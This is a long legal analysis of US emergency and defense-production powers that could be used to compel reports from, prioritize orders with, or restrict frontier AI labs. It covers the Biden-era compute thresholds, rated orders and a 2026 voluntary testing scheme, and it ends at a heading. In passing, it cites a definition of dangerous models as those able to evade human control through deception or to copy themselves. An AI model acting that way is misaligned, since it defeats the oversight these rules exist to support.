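# Emergency Laws the US Government Could Use to Control AI Companies

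## The powers and how to check that one is available

US law gives the President standing powers over private industry. Some require a declared national emergency, and others he can invoke at any time on national defense grounds. Congress wrote most of them between 1948 and 1977, for steel mills, aircraft parts, patents and foreign bank accounts. It has passed no emergency statute for artificial intelligence, so an administration that wanted to control an AI company without new legislation would have to base its demand on one of the older laws.

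The companies at issue are frontier AI developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Training produces model weights, a file containing the very long list of numbers that makes up the finished model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so troops in a lab's offices would not necessarily control the model, and an agency with a copy would not need the offices. Labs rent much of their computing power ("compute") from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so an order to the cloud company could slow or stop a lab's work even if it didn't name the lab. Staff are harder to control, because the main priority statute excludes employment contracts and cannot force a researcher to stay. The government is also a large customer of the labs and can withdraw its business. Foreign users and shareholders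 bring a lab under the laws on foreign transactions.

An order can direct an AI company, restrict it or take it over. Directing means making the company do something, such as filing a report or serving the government ahead of other customers. Restricting means forbidding something, such as selling to foreigners or publishing an invention. In a takeover, the government takes possession of the property, and the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation. A statute that authorizes one of these often doesn't authorize the others. For example, the power to have government orders filled first at a factory does not allow the government to run the factory.

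The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which Congress passed for the Korean War, comes up most often. Three of its original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lets the President allocate scarce supplies among users and require companies to accept government contracts and perform them first (officials call these rated orders). Title III funds new capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the power to demand information from businesses.

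The table matches each demand a government might make of a lab to the statute that comes closest to supporting it.

| Demand | Statute | What must exist first | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on models or security | DPA Title VII, section 705 | A need for the information to enforce or administer the DPA; no emergency | Fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| Serve the government first | DPA Title I, section 101 | A finding that the order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense; no emergency | Fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
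| Change terms of use or retrain a model | No statute written for it. Nearest: DPA Title I, or pressure through a supply-chain-risk designation (10 U.S.C. 3252) | For Title I, as above. For a designation, a written determination that national security requires it and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Title I penalties, or exclusion from Pentagon contracts |
| Hand over facilities | Military Selective Service Act, section 18 | A presidential order for goods that Congress authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program, and a company's failure to fill it | Government possession, with compensation; up to three years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
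| Cut off foreigners | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat with a substantially foreign source | Civil: $250,000 (indexed to inflation) or twice the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years |
| Keep an invention secret | Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application, and a defense agency's opinion that disclosure would harm national security | Loss of the patent; up to two years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both |

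The DPA fines are trivial for companies of this size, even though a general provision of the federal criminal code raises the maximum to $200,000 for a convicted corporation. Orders are enforceable mainly because section 706 of the DPA lets the government ask a court to compel compliance. A company that disobeys the court's order is in contempt of court.

### From the statute to a valid order

Someone who has to sign or judge an order can settle many questions before reaching any constitutional one, starting with whether the power has expired. IEEPA, section 18 and the Invention Secrecy Act have no expiry date. Most of the DPA does, and Congress has recently been changing that date every few months.

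The next thing to check is whether the power's trigger has been met. The President can use IEEPA only after declaring an emergency. Title I of the DPA requires a finding about the national defense but no emergency, and the DPA's information power requires only that the request relate to administering the DPA. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026) in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, the information power lets the President obtain from any person what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". A missing finding is among the easiest defects to spot in an order and among the easiest for the government to fix.

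It also matters who signs the order. The DPA gives its powers to the President, who delegates them mainly through Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in March 2012. That executive order divides the Title I power by type of resource: Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transport, the Pentagon has water, and Commerce has all other materials, services and facilities. AI models and rented compute fall into that last category, so the Secretary of Commerce holds the power to put the government first in a lab's queue. The Pentagon can place rated orders for them only because Commerce's regulations allow it.

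Before Commerce can use Title I to support a program, Executive Order 13603 also requires an official from another department to determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes this determination for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for most others. If an order controls how a material circulates in the general civilian market, the department must also make the extra findings in the statute, and the President must approve them.

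A September 2026 order, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, changed who can use the act's energy powers. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it gives the Secretaries of the Interior and of Energy independent authority, alongside Commerce, over specified DPA powers on energy production, construction, distribution and use, and sets up a process for disputes between Interior and Energy. The change would affect a lab through a data center's electricity supply. Three secretaries may now hold a relevant power, so the recipient of an order needs to know which of them signed it and under which delegation.

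The last check is whether the statute's wording covers the target. The DPA defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. AI is not a separate category, so an official has to tie the order to one of those programs. That is easy when the order concerns a model that the Pentagon runs on its classified networks. It is much harder when the order is to stop training a model because officials think it is dangerous, since Congress wrote Title I to get goods and services delivered. A valid emergency does not give the President powers that the statute leaves out. In 2026, the Supreme Court left the President free to declare emergencies but ruled that IEEPA does not give him the power he had claimed to impose tariffs.

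### How a national emergency starts, continues and ends

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs most statutes that depend on a presidential declaration of emergency, but it does not define an emergency. The President declares one by issuing a proclamation, sending it to Congress immediately and publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official documents.

Declaring an emergency does not activate any powers by itself. The President must also specify which legal provisions he or his officials will use, either in the declaration or in an executive order that he publishes and sends to Congress. If he declared an emergency over AI-enabled cyberattacks and named only a military construction statute, officials could not use that declaration to block a lab's foreign customers until he added IEEPA. Adding it takes only another signature, so the requirement mainly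 creates a record of the powers the President claims. IEEPA has a stricter rule that requires a new declaration for each new threat, so an old emergency over China or Iran would not automatically cover a domestic lab's dealings with everyone else.

An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress within the ninety days before that date. Presidents routinely renew emergencies. The one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has lasted more than four decades.

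The President can also end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by joint resolution. The act requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider such a vote. The original act let the two chambers end an emergency without the President's signature. The Supreme Court ruled out that kind of legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, and in 1985 Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Congress therefore needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency that the President wants to keep. In 2019 it passed two resolutions to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to fund a border wall, but he vetoed both and Congress failed to override him.

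Ending an emergency does not cancel penalties a company has already incurred or stop proceedings already under way. If a lab broke a valid emergency order in March, the emergency's end in June would not be a defense.

### The expiry date of the Defense Production Act

Title I and the information power don't require that procedure, but they are subject to a sunset clause, section 717(a) of the DPA. Most of the DPA expires on the date in that clause unless a new law extends it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations of DPA provisions since 1950. Congress has missed the date at least twice in the past 40 years.

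The most recent lapse in the Defense Production Act (DPA) began on 1 October 2025, the day after a six-year extension expired. The government had also shut down for lack of funding. The law that reopened it, *Public Law 119-37* (2025), took effect on 12 November and extended the DPA to 30 January 2026. The earlier lapse was much longer, lasting from October 1990 to August 1991, and covered the whole Gulf War.

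A further extension moved the date to 30 September 2026. The next one is easy to overlook because it is in H.R. 6500, which began as a bill on African trade preferences and became a stopgap funding law. Section 2004, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, changes "September 30, 2026" to "December 11, 2026" in section 717(a) of the DPA. The President signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so there was no gap on 1 October.

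Congress had not replaced the December date by the start of that month. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that lawmakers had a handful of legislative days left and were discussing another stopgap into February or March. The administration had reportedly suggested 31 March. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported on 3 December that the deadline was still unresolved, and that most Senate bills needed 60 votes and therefore some Democratic support. A stopgap that only continued funding would not extend the DPA. H.R. 6500 provided funding in one division and extended the DPA in another, and a new law would need its own clause on section 717(a). Without that clause, a Title I order dated 12 December or later would have no DPA authority.

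Four provisions have no expiry date:

- Section 104 bars wage and price controls under the DPA unless Congress authorizes them.
- Section 707 shields companies from liability for harm that results from complying with a DPA order.
- Section 708 allows competing companies to make voluntary agreements for national defense under government supervision.
- Section 721 is the basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that reviews foreign acquisitions and some other foreign investments.

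None of the four lets an official place a rated order with a lab or require it to report generally on its models. Only CFIUS could still hurt a lab during a lapse, since it can keep examining a foreign stake in the lab.

A lapse affects existing orders less than new ones. Section 717 has a saving clause for contracts, guarantees and other obligations that the government entered into before the termination date, so a lab that had accepted a rated order in September 2025 still had to perform the contract in October. A separate federal statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law before it expired. It is less clear how far the government could keep enforcing the order's priority. The saving clause covers carrying out the contract, but a lab could argue that it does not require putting the rated order ahead of one that a private customer places during the gap. New orders are a clearer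 case, since a lab that received its first DPA order on 15 October 2025 could have treated it as an ordinary offer and declined.

The government has a fallback for military supplies. In January 1991, during the long lapse, George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which delegated priority powers from other statutes, including section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act. Those powers kept military orders ahead of others during the Gulf War. They would be awkward to apply to AI, because section 18 covers articles and materials for the exclusive use of the armed forces, while a lab usually sells access to a model that runs on shared machines and serves thousands of customers.

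Another thing to check is whether a late extension is backdated. The flood insurance section of H.R. 6500 has a clause that would have applied the section from 30 September if Congress had acted late, but section 2004 has no such clause. If Congress restores the DPA after a gap, the wording of the new law will determine whether an order issued during the gap gains any authority.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

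H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), is a longer-term replacement that would extend the expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. Warren Davidson, a Republican, and four co-sponsors from both parties introduced it in February 2026. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April.

Its most important change for AI companies is a new condition on Title I. The government could use the Title I powers only to address an emergency declared by the President, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency determined by the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a condition on the priority power generally. Under that reading, the Pentagon could no longer send a lab a rated order based on a national defense finding alone.

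The bill's wording supports a narrower reading. It puts the emergency condition in section 101(b), which in the current DPA restricts only one use of Title I, controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The bill adds no emergency condition to section 101(a), the source of rated orders. It only deletes "or appropriate" there, so that the President would have to find an order necessary. On this reading, rationing AI chips among all American buyers would require a declared emergency, but a single rated order to a lab would not. This reading seems to fit the text better, though the Congressional Research Service's view shows that the other could be seriously argued in court. Congress could settle the matter by moving the condition to section 101(a).

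Even the broad version might restrain a President less than it appears to, because he declares emergencies himself, no statute defines what counts as one, and dozens are usually in force at any time. The condition would still limit him somewhat. Any use of Title I would have to address the declared emergency, and a lab could challenge a loose connection in court. The President would also have to say publicly what the emergency was.

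The bill would also make several smaller changes relevant to labs. The government could control a material's civilian distribution for no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days after a report to Congress. The maximum fine for breaking a Title I order, or for refusing to supply information, would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. The President could not use the information power to obtain sensitive personal data. Agencies could waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. A new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology would study what such technologies, including AI, could do for national defense work.

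H.R. 7688 would also shift authority within the executive branch. The director of the Office of Management and Budget would become executive director of the Defense Production Act Committee, the interagency body that now mainly reports on Title I, and would take over coordination of Title I from the President. Agency officials, rather than the President, would make many decisions about Title III money. The government could not use DPA money to buy shares that would bring its stake in a company to 15 percent or more. Because the bill renumbers Title III as Title II and Title VII as Title III, any order or contract that cites a title by number would need to be rechecked after enactment.

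The Congressional Research Service found no Senate companion bill to H.R. 7688 as of 13 August. If H.R. 7688 has not become law when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it expires and would have to be reintroduced.

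## Requiring AI companies to report on their models

Reporting is the only demand in the table above that a US administration has already imposed on AI developers as a group. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used section 705 of the DPA, which covers information gathering, to compel companies to describe the models they were building. Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement a year later, and in June 2026 he signed another that relies on voluntary cooperation. Congress has not amended section 705 since 2003, so the power that Commerce used is still in the statute.

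### What section 705 allows

Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Commerce officials could therefore send a lab a questionnaire, subpoena its test logs, visit its data center or question its head of security under oath. A subpoenaed witness has the right to a lawyer and to a record of the testimony.

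The request must relate to administering the DPA. The President must also issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a competent authority has defined the inquiry's scope and purpose, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. For example, if the National Security Agency (NSA) had already tested a model, the lab could object to a compulsory request for the same results.

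If a company asks the government to keep its answers confidential, officials may not publish or disclose them unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that willfully refuses to report. The rule gives less protection against sharing within the government. Congress added a paragraph in 1953 that barred the price-control office from passing its information to most other agencies, but removed it in 1992, and the remaining text does not mention sharing between agencies. The Pentagon might therefore read a report that a lab submits to Commerce.

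A section 705 request burdens a company less than an order to produce something. A rated order can make a lab's paying customers wait, while a company that has answered a section 705 request can go on training, selling and releasing its models as before. Answering mainly takes staff time and risks a leak. Officials might try to stretch section 705 to demand the model weights, since a weights file is both a record and property. But the section lets the government obtain information and inspect property, and a copy of the weights would give it a working model. A lab would have a strong argument that such a demand goes beyond inspection and takes its property.

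It is unclear when the President's power to demand information under section 705 would end if the DPA lapsed. The section grants this power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", but the DPA's sunset clause also covers section 705. During a lapse, officials could argue that the two-year clause lets them keep demanding information, for instance to check whether companies had obeyed earlier orders. A lab would argue that the power ended when section 705 expired. The lab's reading seems stronger for a new reporting program, because little of the DPA would be left to administer.

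### What Executive Order 14110 required

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these as models trained on broad data, useful for many purposes, and with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They also had to be capable of performing well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards that stopped users from reaching these abilities.

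A covered company had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training activities, with the physical and cyber protections around them;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. This interim wording did not require testing, so a company that had not tested its model for a danger had no result to report. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute,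 describes section 4.2 as imposing testing and reporting requirements, which is stronger than the interim wording.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to cloud companies and individuals as well as labs. A separate part of section 4.2, on foreign customers of cloud companies, relied on IEEPA instead of the DPA.

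### Where the thresholds fall

Nobody can know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so a reporting duty based on the definition alone would have been hard to apply to planned models. The order required Commerce to set technical conditions and provided interim ones based on computing power, which a company can calculate in advance. Commerce proposed somewhat different conditions in September 2024.

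| Trigger | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, links faster than 100 gigabits a second, all in one data center | Maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second "without sparsity", links faster than 300 gigabits a second, no single-site condition |

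Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. Two of the six come from running the model on the token, and about four from working out how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation counts only these active ones. For a model with 10¹² active parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens, it gives:

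6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The company would have to report this model, which is 20 percent over the threshold. It could have stayed under by stopping training at about 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens. Whether a model exceeds the threshold also depends on how operations are counted. Chips do most of this computation in steps that multiply two numbers and add a third, and Commerce's proposal counted each step as two operations. A company that counted each step as one would get 6 × 10²⁵ and conclude that it didn't have to report the model.

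The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. A model with 20 billion parameters would cross it after about 830 billion tokens.

The number of chips a cluster needs to reach 10²⁰ operations a second depends on the chips' generation and the number format. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them. Nvidia's B200, from the following generation, performs roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵, so it would take about 44,000. The B200 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 22,000 would be enough. Neither the order nor the proposal specified the number format, so the owner of 30,000 B200s could plausibly argue that the cluster was above or below the threshold. The proposal did specify speed "without sparsity," which excludes the doubled speed that manufacturers often advertise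 for chips that can skip zeros in a set pattern.

At its theoretical maximum, a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second would perform 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training might reach 40 percent of that speed and take about 29 days. The smallest reportable cluster could therefore train the smallest reportable model in about a month. A company with half as much hardware could train the same model in about two months, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

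### The first reports and the proposed quarterly rule

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said it required companies to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that it had used the DPA to compel reports, "especially AI safety test results". The confidentiality rule makes it hard for outsiders to judge how useful the answers were.

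On 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's industrial surveys, proposed making the reports permanent. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company above a threshold would email the bureau on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January about its plans for the following six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete response and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

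The proposal applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It acknowledged that the 10²⁶ threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the early reports would have been mostly about plans.

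Commerce's proposal went beyond the order by adding a fourth subject for its questions: other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. The proposal attributed this category to section 4.2, but that section lists only the three subjects above. Such an open-ended category would have let officials ask a lab about almost anything it was doing.

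The proposal also had a gap, because its threshold applied to a "training run", defined as any process by which a model learns from data, while the order's applied to all the computing power used to train a model. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text first and refine it afterwards. If the first stage took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the second took 4 × 10²⁵, a developer could argue that neither run reached the threshold, although the model had used 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

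Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. This removed the instruction that the quarterly rule would have carried out. A lab that had willfully ignored the 2024 survey would still have been liable, because section 706 of the DPA preserves liability for offenses committed before an order under the act ends.

### Whether section 705 can support standing reports

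Trump revoked Biden's order before any court had ruled on whether its use of section 705 was lawful. Critics thought Biden had used a power to study the industrial base to impose ongoing regulation on private research.

They could point first to how Commerce normally uses the power. Its surveys help the Pentagon and other agencies assess the industries that supply them, with questions about employment, supply chains, finances and production. In November 2026, for instance, Newsroom America published an announcement that the Pentagon and Commerce would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations on what was holding back 3D printing in defense production. Such a survey has a defined subject and an end, whereas the AI reports would have recurred every quarter for as long as a company stayed above a threshold. The AI reports also concerned products that the government had not ordered.

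Critics also argue that Congress wrote the DPA to secure supplies, whereas much of section 4.2 was about dangers to the public. The Mercatus paper notes that worries about algorithmic discrimination and job losses also motivated the order, and these have even less to do with defense production. If the government can require any industry that might matter to defense to report on its research indefinitely, section 705 has hardly any limit. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear statutory language before they accept that the executive has a power of great economic or political significance. Critics would argue that a clause about administering the DPA does not clearly authorize supervision of a whole field of research.

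The government's reply starts with the wording of section 705, which covers "any person", lets the President decide what is necessary or appropriate, and expressly mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping. In 2003 Congress added that the power "includes" obtaining information for studies of the industrial base's capacity to support national defense, which suggests that such studies are only one use among several. The comparison with the tariff case also helps the government, because section 705 mentions reports whereas IEEPA does not mention tariffs. A duty to report is also much less intrusive than a duty to get permission, which makes the major questions doctrine harder to invoke.

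In its 2024 proposal, Commerce explained how the reporting requirement related to defense production. Commerce said the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models, and whether it should support development, because makers of military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI. The government needed test results because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces depended on. It also had to prepare the defense industry for hostile use of AI, including to develop weapons.

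The argument is convincing for the number of suppliers, the reliability of their models and the security of the weights, all of which a Pentagon buyer would want to know. It is weaker for tests of whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons. Commerce said the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter the danger, which is possible but sounds like a reason found afterwards. A court would probably uphold a one-time survey on AI supply and could well uphold a recurring one. The open-ended fourth category and the questions about public safety would be most at risk, and a careful drafter would tie each to a specific defense program.

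### The voluntary scheme of June 2026

The Trump administration took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June. An earlier draft would reportedly have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release; the signed order reduced this to 30 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), the White House pulled the earlier draft on 21 May after the President reportedly raised concerns that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models.

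Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would receive it early.

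Under the order, the government's access to a model lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", and a public launch could come later still. If a lab gave the government access on 1 September, the lab could give the model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public in November. Press and legal summaries describe the 30 days more broadly, as a period before release.

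Unlike Biden's scheme, this one is voluntary, and it differs in other ways too. A lab could calculate whether it had crossed Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it has to ask the government how its model compares with a classified benchmark. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while the 2023 order also covered biological weapons and self-replication. But officials with access to a model can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's account of its results, so participating labs face closer inspection than under the 2024 survey.

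Section 3 also states that nothing in it should be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This disclaimer only prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority for a license, so Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) overstated its effect by describing it as an explicit prohibition on such requirements. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws and states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A lab therefore could not rely on the disclaimer to resist a demand under the DPA.

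The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as expanding voluntary national security oversight without formal licensing. Section 3 sets no penalty for refusing, but some companies will feel freer to refuse than others. The labs sell to the government, and after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic earlier in 2026, a lab might hesitate to be the one that refuses.

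### Whether a new administration could restore compulsory reports

A President could restore compulsory reporting by executive order while the DPA is in force, without declaring an emergency or going to Congress. Executive Order 14409 would not prevent this, because a reporting requirement is not a licensing requirement, and a President can replace an earlier executive order anyway.

Commerce might not need a new order to revive the reports. Its 2024 proposal traced the department's authority to Executive Order 13603, the general delegation from 2012, which Trump's revocation of the Biden order did not touch. The Secretary could define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, confirm that no agency already had the data, and send a survey. However, the Paperwork Reduction Act bars penalties for ignoring a federal information request that lacks a valid control number from the Office of Management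 and Budget. In 2024 Commerce planned to use the number it already had for industrial-base surveys. Before using that number again, officials would need to check that the approval was still valid and covered the new questions.

The government can issue a survey faster than a rule. The 2024 survey went out in under three months, while the quarterly reporting rule took more than ten months to propose, plus another month for public comments. A new administration could start with a survey and work on the rule while the answers came in. It would also have to reconsider the thresholds. As chips improve, more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the old threshold would cover more companies than Commerce's 2024 estimate of at most 15.

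After an accident or a theft of model weights, a subpoena to a single lab would be easier to defend than either of the other approaches, because it would cover a specific matter and last for a limited time.

These reporting requirements would not let officials stop a lab from training or releasing a model. A lab could report a planned training run on 15 April and begin it on 16 April, and it could release a model even if the model's test results alarmed the government. Officials would need a different power to change the lab's plans.

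## Putting government orders ahead of other customers

Title I of the DPA lets officials decide which customers a company serves first, by issuing "rated" contracts and orders that take priority over others. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million of these in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about a thousand a day, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited in Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Most are routine military purchases. NDIA, a trade association for defense contractors, gives mine-resistant vehicles and surveillance platforms as examples. The same rules would apply to a rated order for a lab's models or a cloud company's chips.

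### The powers in section 101

Section 101 of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* as 50 U.S.C. 4511, gives the President three powers in its subsection (a):

- **Priority.** He can require a company to perform a contract ahead of any other if he deems the contract necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.
- **Compelled acceptance.** To secure that priority, he can make any person he finds capable of the work accept the contract.
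- **Allocation.** He can divide up materials, services and facilities among users, choosing the method, the amounts and any conditions that he thinks the national defense calls for.

If the Pentagon already rents computing power from Amazon, officials can use priority to make Amazon serve the Pentagon before other customers. If Amazon had refused the Pentagon's business, officials would also need compelled acceptance. Allocation does not depend on a particular customer's order, so officials could use it to reserve part of every cloud company's capacity before any agency had asked for it. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991, which matters for AI because cloud customers usually buy time on machines rather than the machines.

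Subsection (b) also bars the President from using section 101 to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he makes two findings. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. Summaries of the act disagree about how far this condition reaches. The Congressional Research Service describes the findings as a condition for using Title I at all. If that were right, the Pentagon could not send a lab a rated order until the President had found the lab's product scarce.

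The statute's wording does not support that reading. An order that moves one customer up a queue does not control how a material is distributed among civilian buyers. Congress could have written the broader condition, as it did in subsection (c) on energy supplies, which requires findings before the President can either "require priority performance of contracts or orders" or control distribution. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code explain that in 1953 Congress kept the section 101 powers for defense production and generally ended them for the civilian market. Commerce's regulation accordingly requires the findings only for certain allocations. In practice, the government places a thousand priority orders a day, and Presidents do not make scarcity findings for them.

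Donald Trump did make the findings in March 2020, to control the civilian supply of medical goods. Executive Order 13909 declared that protective equipment, ventilators and other resources for fighting COVID-19 met the test in subsection (b). An order rationing AI chips among all American buyers would need a similar declaration. It is less clear whether an order rationing rented computing time would need one, because subsection (b) mentions only materials. Chips are materials, and Commerce's definition of materials includes services "ancillary" to their use, so a cloud company could argue that renting out chips is covered too.

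### How a rated order works

Commerce runs the system through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System regulation, 15 C.F.R. part 700. It has authorized the Pentagon, the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration to place rated orders, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). Each order must support an approved program. The published list includes ships, ammunition, and electronic and communications equipment, but no program for AI. The Pentagon might use the electronics or "miscellaneous" category for AI, and Homeland Security might cite critical infrastructure protection if it wanted a model to find flaws in power grid software.

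Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a rated order needs four elements:

- a priority rating and the symbol of the program it supports;
- a specific delivery date or dates;
- the signature of a person authorized to place it;
- a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the recipient must follow the regulation.

"As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. A letter from the Secretary of Defense demanding immediate service, without a rating or a date, would therefore not be a rated order. But the Pentagon can add a rating to a contract it already has with a lab, and the lab must give the contract priority from the day it receives the change.

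Rated orders are either DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of unrated work, and a DX order goes ahead of both. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can give a military program DX status, so a DX order for AI computing would need a decision by one of them. When two orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier first performs the one with the earlier delivery date or, if the dates are the same, the one it received first. Commerce can issue a directive that overrides both ratings.

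A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must give written reasons for a rejection. For emergency preparedness, the order can shorten the deadline to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent or 6 hours if one has already occurred. A lab's lawyers could do little more in that time than check the four elements.

The company must reject an order if it can't deliver by the date requested, or if delivery would interfere with orders of equal or higher rating that it has already accepted. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet. A full book of commercial customers is not a reason to reject. The regulation also lists five grounds on which a company may refuse, provided it does not discriminate among customers:

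| Optional ground | How it might apply to AI |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | A lab might cite its rules on acceptable use |
| The supplier does not supply the item or perform the service | A lab that sells only access to models might refuse to supply bare computing time |
| The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | A lab might refuse access to a model that only its staff use |
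| The buyer, other than the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself | A lab might refuse a rival that wanted computing time of a kind the rival also sells |
| Accepting would violate another Commerce rule or order under the DPA or related laws | A cloud company might have to keep the capacity free under an allocation order |

The own-use ground only partly protects a company that has sold some of the item in the past two years. The company must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production that it sold, whichever is greater. A lab that had charged a few banks to try an unreleased model could therefore lose part of this protection. All five grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", which lets officials override them. It is less clear how far Commerce could use that phrase to change a lab's terms or its model.

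A rated order takes priority over unrated orders, but it doesn't entitle the government to a discount. The supplier can't charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders or impose different terms.

The expiry of the DPA makes it unclear whether agencies can still place rated orders under framework contracts that they rated before the lapse. Haynes Boone suggests that they arguably can, because the saving clause protects the carrying out of existing contracts. A company could counter by citing the regulation, which treats each purchase under a framework contract without delivery dates as rated from the day the supplier receives that purchase order. During a lapse, the rating would then date from a time when the government had no power to impose one.

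### Suppliers and penalties

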